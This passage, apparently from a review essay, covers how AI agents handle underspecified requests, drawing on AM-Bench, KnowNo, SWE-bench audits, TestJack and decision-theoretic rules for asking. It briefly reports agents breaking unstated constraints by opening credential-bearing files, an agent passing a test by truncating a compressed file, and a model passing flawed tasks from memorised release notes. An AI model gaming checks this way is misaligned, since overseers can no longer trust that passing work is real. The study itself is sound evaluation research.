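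Exploring the code before asking questions seems to work better. The two Claude Sonnet models usually did this, then asked only about what they could not find there. Claude Sonnet 4 got nearly as much information from about four questions per problem as Qwen 3 Coder got from six. Some of Qwen's questions were about details already in the code, where only one answer was possible.

### Unclear goals, context and constraints

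Huang and colleagues use *AM-Bench* to compare how much damage different gaps in a request do. Its 48 tasks include filling in forms, repairing software and scheduling meetings. Each task also has six vaguer variants, which leave the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. The team ran all seven versions of each task three times with each of five models in each of four harnesses (the programs that manage a model's context and tool calls), for a total of 20,160 runs.

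Success requires both completion and compliance, which are scored separately. Completion means the agent produced the required result by the required steps, and compliance means it broke none of the intended constraints. The rows for unclear instructions show averages over the ambiguous and missing variants.

| Instructions | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
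| Unclear goal | 19.8% | 93.4% | 18.7% |
| Unclear context | 25.7% | 91.8% | 23.6% |
| Unclear constraints | 74.9% | 25.7% | 16.8% |

Unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut compliance by 73.0 points but completion by only 2.1, so the agents finished the work but broke the rules. As in *Ambig-DS*, a user who checks only the result will find nothing wrong.

The figure for unclear goals is harder to interpret. Because nobody answered the agents' questions, an agent that stopped to ask what the user wanted usually counted as not completing the task. But under the rule, an agent should ask when several goals are possible, so some of the 57.2 points reflect good behaviour.

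Huang and colleagues partly correct for this with an estimate. For every run in which the agent asked a question, they substitute the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. This raises success from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 percent when the constraints were missing, because agents seldom asked about constraints. The estimate assumes that the user would have supplied everything the agent lacked.

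A model's success with complete instructions was also a poor predictor of its success with unclear ones. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success on complete tasks and the lowest average success across the six unclear conditions.

### A robot that asks when several options remain

Roboticists had already automated a version of the counting rule. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presented KnowNo, a method for robots that use a language model to plan. In the paper's opening example, a person asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the counter has two bowls on it, one plastic and one metal.

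The model proposes four possible actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is correct, and its probability for each option's letter serves as a confidence score. These scores are often wrong, so the method calibrates them with conformal prediction, a statistical technique.

Calibration requires a few hundred example situations in which a person has marked the correct action. For each example, the researchers compute 1 − *f*, where *f* is the model's confidence in the correct action. They then use these values to choose a threshold *q*. In the basic version, with *N* examples and a tolerated failure rate ε, *q* is the ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest value. With 400 examples and a tolerated failure rate of 15 percent, it is the 341st smallest. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option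 with a confidence of at least 1 − *q*. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks the person to choose.

As long as new situations resemble the examples, the correct action is among the remaining options with a probability of at least 1 − ε. If the person always answers correctly and the robot can carry out the action, the robot succeeds at least that often. When a real robot arm sorted toy food according to partly hidden preferences, the planner was right in 76 percent of trials with KnowNo and 41 percent without it. But the robot asked questions at 58 percent of steps, and at least once in 92 percent of trials. With a simpler way of choosing the options, tuned to the same success rate, it asked at 72 percent of steps.

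KnowNo counts the options the model cannot rule out rather than the readings a request has, and the two numbers can differ considerably. In the kitchen tasks, the robot asked for help in 67 percent of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and 86 percent with GPT-3.5, although the instructions were equally clear. This was partly because GPT-3.5 tended to favour the letters D and E whatever they stood for. A person who tolerates fewer mistakes also gets a larger set of options, and therefore more questions about the same request.

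Ren and colleagues also extended the method to requests with several correct answers. Their example is a person who wants a soda and would be happy with either the Coke or the Sprite on the table. For calibration, the extension treats the acceptable option with the highest model confidence as the correct one. This guarantees, at the chosen rate, that at least one acceptable option remains in the set. But the robot still asks whenever the set has more than one member, so if Coke and Sprite both remain, the person has to choose between them even though either would be fine.

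Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of options or improve the questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the planner's language model and builds its sets by the same procedure. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) tries to leave exactly one option as often as possible while keeping the average set small, a direction Ren and colleagues had suggested. KnowNo assumes that people always answer correctly, so *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) designs questions that are easier to answer. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) adds the case where every action the robot has considered is bad and it may need to learn a new one. These improvements are useful, but a smaller set can still contain both a Coke and a Sprite.

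### The free meeting room

The soda case is like the request to book any free meeting room. If three rooms are free, a planner might give each a confidence of about a third. With a threshold of 0.2 for keeping an option, all three remain, and the agent asks which one to book even though the user has already said it doesn't matter.

A defender of the counting rule can reply that it applies to interpretations of a request, not to ways of carrying it out. "Any free room" has one interpretation, and all three bookings satisfy it. *Ambig-DS* supports this reply. An agent that knows its target and its measure of success still has to choose among many kinds of model, but Stoisser and colleagues do not treat those choices as separate framings. They counted Claude Haiku 4.5's needless questions about tasks with a clear target as over-asking, and 88 percent of those questions concerned style.

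This reply works for the meeting room but causes a problem for the smart lock. "Give my guest access tomorrow" can also be read in a single way, as a request for access at some point tomorrow, and either a whole day or a single hour would satisfy it. If the choice of room is only a way of carrying out the request, the choice of hours could be too. The word "any" helps to separate the cases, but people often say "book a room" when they mean any room. To count the hours as different readings but the rooms as one, the defender needs a criterion besides the wording, and the obvious candidate is which outcomes the user would mind.

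The number of readings also depends on how hard somebody looks for them. One *Ambig-DS* task about bicycle rentals offered two candidate columns. Gemini 3 Flash interpreted them as rentals by casual and by registered users, names it had not seen in the data, and predicted their sum, which was a third reading. Almost any request has a second reading if far-fetched ones count, so an agent that followed the rule literally would hardly ever start work. The checklist excludes far-fetched readings by requiring "reasonable" ones, but deciding which readings are reasonable takes judgement. When three language models applied the checklist separately, they agreed with the human-reviewed decisions about plausible alternatives in 78 to 89 percent of cases.

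### Constraints that nobody stated

Counting readings can also miss a problem. In the missing-constraints condition of *AM-Bench*, the evaluator still enforces the constraints, and none of the 2,880 runs succeeded.

One task is to find three times for a customer meeting and draft an invitation. The full request forbids the agent from opening protected profiles or validation packets, and the tool descriptions warn that these contain private information and credentials. The version with missing constraints drops the prohibition and the warnings, and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that follows this instruction and opens the packet fails for non-compliance.

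Some of the forbidden tools have names that might make a careful agent hesitate, such as one for a "shadow audit packet" in a task about directory permissions. But in the meeting task, the agent has permission to use the material and no sign that it is sensitive, so a human assistant would probably open it too. The zero shows how much agents rely on users to state their constraints, but it is weak evidence that agents are reckless.

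This case is also a difficulty for the counting rule. The edited request has only one reading, which allows the packet and is wrong. In the notation of *Ambig-DS*, *C*(*o*) has one member, which is not the intended framing. Under the rule, the agent should therefore go ahead. It could avoid the mistake only by suspecting a restriction that nothing available to it suggests, and an agent that suspicious would ask about everything.

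### A count that already depends on what matters

*Ambig-DS* does not treat a task as underspecified just because it has a second reading. Its third requirement is that the choice between framings should change a decision that a competent solver ought to make. *Ambig-DS* screened 75 tasks from MLE-bench and rejected 14, some of them because a different measure of success would not have changed what a good solver did.

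This makes the formal rule more sensible than it first looks, since *C*(*o*) contains only framings that have passed the checklist. It also means that *Ambig-DS* provides little support for asking about every second reading. Its tasks are all either fully specified or ambiguous in a way that matters, so an agent that asked about every ambiguity would get the same score as one that asked only about the important ones.

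Deciding which ambiguities matter was also one of the harder judgements for the models that checked the tasks. GPT-5.4 agreed with the human-reviewed decisions 89 percent of the time on whether plausible alternatives existed, but only 71 percent on whether the difference between them was relevant to a decision. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 86 and 79 percent of the time, respectively, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well on both questions.

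A wrong-target rate of 63 percent measures how often the agent chose the unintended one of two columns that nobody could have told apart. Because the intended framing is only a scoring convention, the rate does not show that 63 percent of the work was unreasonable. The agent can fairly be criticized for choosing a prediction target without asking, since the two columns lead to different models and only one is useful to the person who made the request. The same criticism would be unfair if the agent had chosen between two free rooms of the same size on the same floor.

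## The view that every outcome the request permits should pass

A user who asks for any free meeting room has left the choice of room to the agent. On this view, the same holds for every choice a request leaves open, so the agent may decide without asking, and a test that fails a permitted outcome is wrong.

The main argument for this view is that it is fair to the agent, which sees the request and its surroundings but never sees the test. A tester who wanted the corner room should have said so in the request. The view also spares users some questions. The agents in *Ambig-SWE* fixed some bugs from vague summaries without asking anything, and on this view they did nothing wrong.

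### Don't care and don't know

Computer scientists distinguish two kinds of choice in a program. *Complexity Results and Practical Algorithms for Logics in Knowledge Representation*, a thesis on automated reasoning, calls a choice "don't know" if it may affect the result and "don't care" if every option is a good one. In its example, a program checks whether anything could fit the description "A, or both B and not B", and has to make a don't-know choice about which half to try first. If it tries A, it finds that something could fit. If it tries the other half, it reaches a contradiction and has to go back and try A, or it will miss the answer. The order in which it applies its rules is a don't-care choice, because it can still succeed whichever rule it applies first.

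Constraints Archive's *Don't Know / Don't Care nondeterminism* gives the everyday example of a teacher who tells a class that one of them must clean the board. The teacher wants a clean board and doesn't care who cleans it.

The two kinds of choice need different standards of correctness. Apt and Olderog (2022), in *Nondeterminism and Guarded Commands*, describe angelic nondeterminism, in which only successful runs count. Robert Floyd's 1967 program for placing eight queens on a chessboard picks a row for each queen and fails if two queens attack each other. Such a program is correct if some run succeeds, even if others fail. With a don't-care choice, every run has to be acceptable. *Calculating modules in contextual logic program refinement* uses S ⊓ T for a specification that an implementer may satisfy with either program S or program T, so whoever writes it must find both acceptable.

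If any of the three meeting rooms would do, the choice of room is a don't-care choice, and the test should accept all three. The hours for the smart lock are a don't-know choice, because only some time windows suit the host. Floyd's program can detect a bad choice and go back, but an agent that gives a guest access for the whole day can't tell whether that was a bad choice, because only the host knows which hours are right.

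Whether a choice is labelled "don't-care" also depends on which results count. According to the thesis, a don't-care choice can still change how fast the program runs, which would matter to a user in a hurry.

### What "take any card" permits

Linguists call "take any card" a choice-offering imperative because it tells the hearer what to do and also grants a choice. They began studying such sentences because of a puzzle from the legal philosopher Alf Ross, who noticed in 1941 that "post this letter" does not imply "post this letter or burn it". In ordinary logic it should, since anyone who posts the letter has done one of the two. Aloni and Ciardelli explain in *A logical account of free choice imperatives* that the longer instruction gives the hearer the option of burning the letter, which the shorter one does not.

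They therefore treat an imperative as a partial description of an option set, the set of courses of action open to the hearer. The option set *s* must meet two conditions:

- Every course of action in *s* complies with the words.
- For each separate way of complying, *s* contains at least one course of action that complies in that way and in none of the others.

If three rooms are free, there are three ways to comply with "book any free room", and the option set must include a course of action for booking each room alone. A test that accepts only the corner room contradicts the request. Aloni and Ciardelli discuss a similar conflict in an example from Frank Veltman, where one doctor tells a patient to drink milk or apple juice and another forbids milk. The patient could obey both by drinking juice, but the doctors still disagree because the first one offered milk.

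This account supports the view but limits it. Booking all three rooms complies with the words, since the agent has booked a free room, but the second condition does not cover it. That condition also requires only one acceptable way of booking the corner room, so it does not cover booking it by cancelling another team's meeting. A fair test therefore has to accept the options the request grants and may reject anything that breaks its words. Outcomes that fit the words but that the user never offered fall between those limits.

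All-day access for the guest is one of them. "Give my guest access tomorrow" names a single action and offers no choice of hours, so its most natural formal version grants no particular time window. But if a linguist wrote it as "at some hours tomorrow", the hours would become options like the rooms. The theory explains what a request grants when it offers a choice, but someone still has to decide whether a given request offers one.

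"Book a room" is less clear than "book any room". Aloni and Ciardelli note that "call some doctor" does not imply "call any doctor", because "some" usually means one from a narrower group that the speaker has in mind. An agent told to "book a room" likewise has to guess which rooms the user has in mind.

The linguist Magdalena Kaufmann links free choice to whose preferences decide between the options. "Finish your paper or take a walk" leaves the decision to the hearer if the hearer's own goals determine which of the two happens. But the choice in "book the large room or the small one" may depend on how many people are coming, in which case the agent should check the guest list before it picks.

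### Three audits of coding benchmarks

Tests in coding benchmarks often fail solutions that the request permits. In SWE-bench, which supplied the bug reports and feature requests for *Ambig-SWE*, the agent changes a project's code. The benchmark then runs the tests that came with the developers' fix, which the agent never sees. The developers wrote those tests to check that fix, often after a long discussion, so the tests may require details that aren't in the report.

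OpenAI has published three audits of such benchmarks: *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026).

| Benchmark and date | Tasks examined | Who judged them | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, August 2024 | 1,699 random tasks | 93 Python developers, three per task | 38.3% had underspecified problem statements; 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions |
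| SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs | At least six engineers per task | 59.4% were flawed: 35.5% had tests that enforced unstated details, 18.8% had tests for functions nobody had requested, and 5.1% had other faults |
| SWE-bench Pro, July 2026 | All 731 public tasks screened, 286 reviewed closely | AI agents with a researcher's final judgement and, separately, five engineers per task | The agent review found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), the engineers 249 (34.1%) |

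In the 2024 audit, OpenAI removed 68.3 percent of the tasks it examined and built SWE-bench Verified from the rest. It dropped a task if any one of the three developers found a serious fault, so it probably discarded some good ones.

One of the faulty tasks came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue report said that a function ignored one of its settings and asked whether that was intended. To pass, the agent had to add a warning that the setting was obsolete, in the exact words the developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not see. An agent that made the setting work would have failed.

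After the cleaning, the best published system built on GPT-4o solved 33.2 percent of the tasks, up from 16 percent on the original benchmark. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the improvement did not come only from removing hard tasks.

The 59.4 percent in the second audit is a share of the tasks that a strong model had trouble with. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16 percent of SWE-bench Verified, and the 362 tasks outside the audit may contain more. In one of the 82, the developers had fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once. The agent's instructions described only one fault, but the tests covered all three.

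Unfair tests also give an advantage to models that remember the missing details. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter, edit_only, which the instructions did not ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software design, reports that the top score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 97 percent by September 2026. If that score covers all 500 tasks, the best system failed about 15 of them and must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. Some of the missing details may be easy to guess from a project's conventions, but probably not all of them.

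OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February and withdrew the recommendation in July. The July audit was more careful about what counts as a flaw. The investigating agents could read the whole project and run its tests, so they could distinguish ambiguity that nearby code resolves from details nobody could have inferred. Engineers and agents did not always agree on what was wrong with a task, and their categories overlapped in 74 percent of cases. Nobody closely reviewed the 445 tasks that the first filter passed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the full set, in which 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were judged unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests.

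Not all of these faults support the view. OpenAI also found tests that checked too little, which was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4 percent of the benchmark. Those tests pass incomplete work, so loosening them would make the benchmark worse.

### Hidden names

Many of the overly strict tests depend on a specific name. A user of pylint, a tool that checks Python code, asked for its diagrams to show the type of each variable. The developers added a helper function called get_annotation, and their tests import it by that name, which the request never mentions. An agent that produces correct diagrams with a helper called read_types fails before the tests check any diagram.

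Benchmark builders usually deal with this by adding hints to the task, but the hints can give away the solution. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) proposes a rule called DefUse for choosing which names to reveal. It compares the project before and after the developers' fix and keeps a new name in only two cases:

- The new code defines the name and the new tests use it.
- The new tests define the name and the new code uses it.

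The researchers argue that revealing these names is necessary because the developers chose them freely but the tests require those exact names, so any name left out could make a correct solution fail. They argue that it is also sufficient because a name that the code and tests don't share cannot affect a test. The agent can rename or remove such a name, and revealing it would only expose the developers' design.

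Researchers compared DefUse with the rules of three existing benchmarks on 131 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Each hint also gave basic facts about the name, such as the file it belongs in.

| Rule for revealing names | Names per task | Solved by GPT 5.6 Luna | Solved by MiniMax M2.5 | Solved by DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.8% | 6.1% | 8.4% |
| DefUse | 1.2 | 69.5% | 15.3% | 13.0% |
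| Doc2Feat-bench | 4.8 | 70.2% | 16.0% | 19.8% |
| FEA-Bench | 7.7 | 71.8% | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 17.2 | 72.5% | 22.1% | 22.1% |

GPT 5.6 Luna, the strongest of the three models, got most of the benefit of seventeen names per task from about one. The weaker models gained more from the longer lists, perhaps because the extra names showed them how to organise the solution. Each model tried each task only once, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

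A second rule, Declaration, limits the hint to each name, its kind, the file it belongs in, whether that file is new and, for a function, the inputs it takes. In a task about language settings for Ansible, a tool for managing computers, that is enough for an agent to write a function the tests can find. The full hint is thirteen times as long and includes the command to run and the error to raise. On the 68 tasks where DefUse found something to reveal, Declaration raised GPT 5.6 Luna's score from 55.9 to 73.5 percent, while names alone resulted in 54.4 percent. The improvement apparently came from specifying where the function belonged and how the tests would call it.

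The necessity argument is a little too strong. The researchers had a language model rate how hard each detail was to recover without the developers' solution. On its scale, 2 means convention narrows the choice and 3 means the developer chose freely. Names averaged 1.88, so an agent could probably have worked out some of them. The sufficiency argument holds for names but not for everything a test can check. DefUse would not have revealed the exact wording of the scikit-learn warning, because a warning's text is not a name.

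### Requirements that a prompt only implies

A test can require less than the request does, as well as more. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for solutions that passed a benchmark's tests but did not do what the prompt asked. Its system reads the prompt, writes new tests for requirements the solution may have missed, and keeps a test only if the developers' reference solution passes it. A second model then checks each test against the prompt and rejects any that requires something the prompt does not. The prompt therefore determines what to test, and the reference solution is used only to confirm that the expected answer is right.

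Accepting every outcome the request permits addresses a weakness of tests written from a reference solution, which may require choices the solution's author happened to make. Yao, Wang and colleagues classify behaviour that the reference solution shows but the original tests miss by whether the prompt states it, implies it or leaves it open. An agent must do what the prompt states but may ignore what it leaves open. Implied behaviour is harder to judge because it depends on what a reader can be expected to infer.

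Their rule for implied requirements depends on how many models skip each one. A model skips a requirement if most of its passing solutions fail the new test for it. If more than half of the models skip the requirement (at least four when there are six models), the rule attributes the omission to the prompt, and no solution fails because of it. Otherwise, the rule treats the requirement as inferable, and solutions that miss it fail.

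In one such task, from the coding benchmark DeepSWE, a program must write its output to a file that the user names after a colon, as in csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv. The prompt does not specify what should happen if the file name also contains a colon. The reference solution handles such names, but many agents' solutions do not. An instruction to split the text only at the first colon would remove the ambiguity.

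Counting models is a clever substitute for asking people, but Yao, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a requirement may be clear even if models skip it. The models' training may have rewarded them only for passing tests, or they may all misread the prompt in the same way. The rule also needs several models, but for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro the team ran only GPT-5.6, twice per task, so one model's habits determined whether the team blamed the prompt.

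TestJack rejected 34.4 percent of 4,487 solutions that had passed their benchmarks' tests. To save money, Yao, Wang and colleagues also tried a version that reused each new test on every other solution to the same task. On three of the benchmarks, the cheaper version rejected 1,863 solutions, but the full audit rejected only 49.2 percent of those. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to underspecified prompts. A test that is valid for one solution can evidently reject many others for choices the prompt allowed.

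TestJack assumes that the original tests never require more than the prompt does, and it examines only solutions that passed. It therefore cannot find the unfair failures that OpenAI's audits uncovered.

### Clearer instructions for computer-use agents

The same problem can make agents that operate a desktop computer look unreliable. If an agent makes one reasonable choice on its first run and a different one on its second, a test that accepts only the first choice records a success and a failure. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, investigated this on OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks. They used each task's evaluation script to rewrite its instructions to state what counted as success, while trying not to reveal how to do the task. They left the evaluators unchanged and ran each agent three times on each task.

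| Model | Average success, original | Average success, clarified | Succeeded all three times, original | Succeeded all three times, clarified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 35.7% | 38.2% |

Clarification helped GPT-5 most. For Kimi 2.5, the gain in tasks solved all three times was too small to rule out chance. Removing the randomness from a model's output was less dependable, making two smaller models more consistent and a third less so.

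In another experiment, a user simulator that knew the evaluation criteria explained what was wrong after each failed attempt, and the agent could retry up to five times. GPT-5 then succeeded in all three runs on 63.2 percent of tasks, compared with 55.7 percent when it learned only that it had failed.

These results fit the view, since some of the original failures may have been choices the request permitted. They do not prove it, because clearer instructions also help an agent that has misunderstood the task. Separating these explanations would require keeping the original instructions and making the evaluators accept every reasonable outcome. Even with clear instructions, GPT-5 failed at least once on 42.4 percent of tasks, so ambiguity explains only part of the unreliability.

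### Four ways to repair a test

A tester who finds that a test rejects permitted outcomes can widen the test, narrow the request, check properties or drop the task.

The most direct remedy under this view is to widen the test, but that is hard to do for programs. DeepSWE uses tests written by hand to accept any implementation of the requested behaviour, but TestJack still rejected 43.5 percent of the solutions that passed them. A test that has to allow for many designs can easily miss a fault in one of them.

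Narrowing the request keeps scoring simple. *τ-bench* does this with detailed customer instructions, and DefUse does it with names. But the score then measures how agents perform when users spell everything out, which real users seldom do. The added details can also leave the agent with less to do.

A property check tests whether an outcome has the features that matter, without comparing it to a stored answer. The eight-queens puzzle has 92 solutions, and a checker can recognise all of them by confirming that no two queens attack each other. For the pylint request, a test could run the tool on a sample program and look for the variable's type in the diagram, whatever the helper function is called. For the meeting room, a test could confirm that the agent booked one free room with enough seats and left every other booking unchanged.

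The hard part is listing enough properties for the test to check. One DeepSWE test required a compressed file to be shorter than another file, and an agent passed by cutting off the end of the compressed file, which made it impossible to decompress. The test should also have decompressed the file and checked its contents.

Dropping the task is sometimes the only honest choice, particularly when neither the request nor the project contains the missing detail. But a benchmark that drops every unclear task cannot measure how agents handle unclear requests. *SLR-Eval* examined the 26 software benchmarks that developers used for 39 major model releases between October 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 24 treat the specification they give the agent as complete and correct.

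Checking properties is usually the best of the four options, because it leaves the request as the user wrote it and does not depend on one reference answer. Revealing a name makes sense when a test has to call a piece of code directly and cannot find it otherwise.

### Outcomes that fit the words but not the user

The main objection to this view is that an outcome can satisfy the words of a request and still be something the user would never accept. Booking all three rooms satisfies "book any free room", and giving a guest all-day access satisfies "give my guest access tomorrow". In *Ambig-DS*, a test that accepted every outcome the request permits would pass a model that predicts the wrong column.

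Coding benchmarks provide some evidence that this happens in practice. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, compares the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of maintainers, who decide what goes into a project. The maintainers would have rejected many changes that passed the tests. METR does not take this as proof of a basic limit on agents' abilities, since human feedback might improve their work. But the result does mean that passing the tests is not enough to make a change acceptable, and tests that accepted still more solutions could not fix that.

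A defender of the view can reply that a request permits less than its words allow. On this reading, "book any free room" never permitted a room too small for the meeting. This is sensible, and OpenAI applied something like it in its July audit when it used the surrounding code to resolve what a task left unclear. But the view loses most of its simplicity, because a tester can no longer determine the permitted outcomes from the request alone and has to know the situation, and often the user. Some requirements may not have occurred even to the user.

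## The view that only consequential ambiguity calls for a question

When a colleague gives an open-ended instruction, most people ask about the parts where a wrong guess would matter and settle the rest themselves. On this view, agents should do the same, and a request is underspecified only if its ambiguity is consequential. The agent should carry out the request when the open choice makes no difference that anyone would care about, ask when it does, and reject the request when there is no acceptable way to fulfil it.

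The rule leads to sensible behavior with both the meeting room and the smart lock. The agent books one of three similar rooms without asking, but it asks the host for the guest's hours unless it has good reason to think all-day access is fine.

The price of this flexibility is that the tester has to know or assume a good deal about the user.

### The rule as a procedure

The four steps below form a procedure for deciding which response to expect. They are drawn from several works, none of which contains the whole sequence.

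1. Check feasibility and permission. The tester crosses out every realisation that the tools cannot carry out, that breaks a rule or that harms someone else's interests. TAI3 has a class for requests the tool does not accept. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, include requests that turn out to be impossible once the agent starts work.
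2. List the outcomes still open after a look at the environment. A guest list may rule out the smallest room, for example. *Ambig-DS* counts readings in this way, and so do Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, a dataset of instructions for a kitchen robot. "Pick up the cup" is ambiguous in their scheme only if the kitchen has more than one cup.
3. Compare those outcomes by their value to the user and by how easily the user could undo them. AmbiK's definition of ambiguity includes the possibility that a wrong choice has undesirable consequences. Chen and colleagues add the idea that an expensive or irreversible action may need approval.
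4. Assign the expected response, as in the table.

| What the tester finds | Expected response | Example | Where the tier comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| No acceptable realisation | Explain the obstacle, and decline or ask for a revised goal | Every room is taken | TAI3; Chen and colleagues |
| Several outcomes of about equal value | Choose one and carry it out | Three similar rooms are free | The value of information |
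| Several outcomes, but common sense settles the choice | Carry it out | Washing vegetables for a salad | Ivanova and colleagues |
| Several outcomes that differ in ways that matter | Ask which one the user wants | The guest's hours | Ivanova and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
| One outcome, but costly if the user does not want it | Ask for approval | The price has risen sharply | Chen and colleagues |

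An agent has to check whether an action is permitted before it considers how much the action would benefit the user. Cancelling another team's booking might get the user the best room, so an agent that looked only at the user's benefit would do it. The results of *AM-Bench* also support this order of checks, because agents given unclear constraints mostly finished the work but broke the rules. Huang and colleagues recommend that the software around the model support targeted questions before any action that depends on an unresolved requirement.

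### What a question is worth

Decision theory can make "matters" precise. A question is useful if the answer might lead the agent to act better than it otherwise would. Its value is therefore the expected utility of acting once the agent knows the right reading, minus the expected utility of the best action available now, minus the utility lost by asking.

Let *P*(*r*) be the probability of a reading *r*, *U*(*a*, *r*) the utility of action *a* if that reading is right, and *c* the cost of the question. If the user's answer always settles the reading, then:

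Value of asking = Σ *P*(*r*) max *U*(*a*, *r*) − max Σ *P*(*r*) *U*(*a*, *r*) − *c*

Both sums run over the readings, and both maxima run over the actions. In the first term, the agent learns the reading and then picks the best action for it. In the second, it has to pick one action for all the readings. If the total is above zero, the agent should ask. *LHAW* describes an ideal agent in these terms but leaves the full calculation to future work.

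For the lock, suppose the probability that the host meant the morning is 0.4, the afternoon 0.4 and the whole day 0.2. All the numbers in the table are illustrative, on a scale where 10 is exactly what the host wanted.

| Access the agent grants | Host meant morning | Host meant afternoon | Host meant all day | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 10 | −5 | 0 | 2 |
| Afternoon | −5 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
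| All day | 2 | 2 | 10 | 3.6 |

Without asking, the agent does best by granting the whole day, which has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. If it knows the answer, it can always reach 10. Asking therefore adds 6.4, and the agent should ask unless the penalty for asking is greater than that.

The agent in TAI3's example also granted all-day access. On these numbers, that was the best guess available, even though the host probably wanted something else. The agent's mistake was guessing instead of asking. A tester who looks only for a better guess would miss this mistake, because the other guesses are worse.

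For the room, suppose the user may slightly prefer one of the three, and each is equally likely to be the favourite. If every room is worth 10, the question adds nothing, because the agent gets 10 either way. If a room other than the favourite is worth 9, the best guess is worth (10 + 9 + 9) ÷ 3, or about 9.33. Asking then adds about 0.67, which the annoyance of being asked may well outweigh. Both requests have three readings, but the question about the lock is worth almost ten times as much.

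Changing the probabilities can have the same effect as changing the stakes. If the guest is the host's sister and the agent is 95 percent sure the host means all day, the all-day grant is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 9.6. The question is now worth only 0.4, although a wrong grant would do as much harm as before.

The wording of the question matters too. In the original lock example, the agent might ask, "Do you mean all day?" With probability 0.2 the host says yes, and the agent gets 10. Otherwise the host says no, which leaves morning and afternoon equally likely. The agent's best action is then to pick one, with an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2.5. The expected value of asking this question is therefore 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 4, so it adds only 0.4, compared with 6.4 for "Which hours?" An oracle that gives credit for any question would score the two equally.

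### Thresholds for acting, asking and doing nothing

The idea is much older than language-model agents. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz applied it to LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. For each message, a text classifier estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask the user, or do nothing.

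Horvitz starts with a program that must either act or do nothing without knowing whether the user wants the service, which gives four possible outcomes. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the service, *L* the user's loss if the program acts when the service is unwanted, and *M* the loss if it does nothing when the service is wanted. Acting is better if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, so the program should act when *p* exceeds *L* ÷ (*L* + *M*). If an unwanted appointment is as bad as a missed one, the threshold is one half. It rises when the user is busy with something else, because an interruption then does more damage, and falls when the user is in a hurry and would miss the help.

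Asking adds a third option to the comparison. A question is usually slightly worse than providing the service when the user wants it, but usually better than an unwanted action when the user doesn't. This creates two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and another between asking and acting.

Suppose, for illustration, that the three options have these utilities:

| Option | User wants the appointment | User does not want it |
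|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |

The program should do nothing if *p* is below about 18 percent, act if it is above about 89 percent, and ask in between. If the appointment were easy to delete, an unwanted one might be worth 0.5 instead of 0, and the upper threshold would drop to 75 percent. The program therefore needs less certainty to take a more reversible action, which is why the third step of the procedure compares outcomes by reversibility.

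When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user continue from there, an option that the three tiers leave out. Horvitz calls this "doing less" but doing it correctly. An agent asked to give a guest access could similarly prepare the entry and leave the hours for the host to fill in. A tester who expects either a completed grant or a question should probably accept this too.

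### Preferences, common sense and safety in a kitchen

AmbiK is an attempt to sort ambiguous requests by the response they deserve. It contains 1,000 pairs of tasks, each with a clear and an ambiguous version, set in a kitchen described by a list of objects. Language models drafted the tasks and people checked them. Ivanova and colleagues sort the ambiguous versions into three types:

- Preferences (42 percent). The robot should pour coffee into "a mug", and the kitchen has a ceramic one and a glass one. A good robot always asks.
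- Common sense (42.5 percent). The instruction is to toast bread without naming the toaster. A good robot mostly gets on with it.
- Safety (15.5 percent). The robot has to heat chicken wings and should know to use a microwave-safe plate. It should again mostly proceed, but an obvious question is more forgivable because a mistake could hurt someone.

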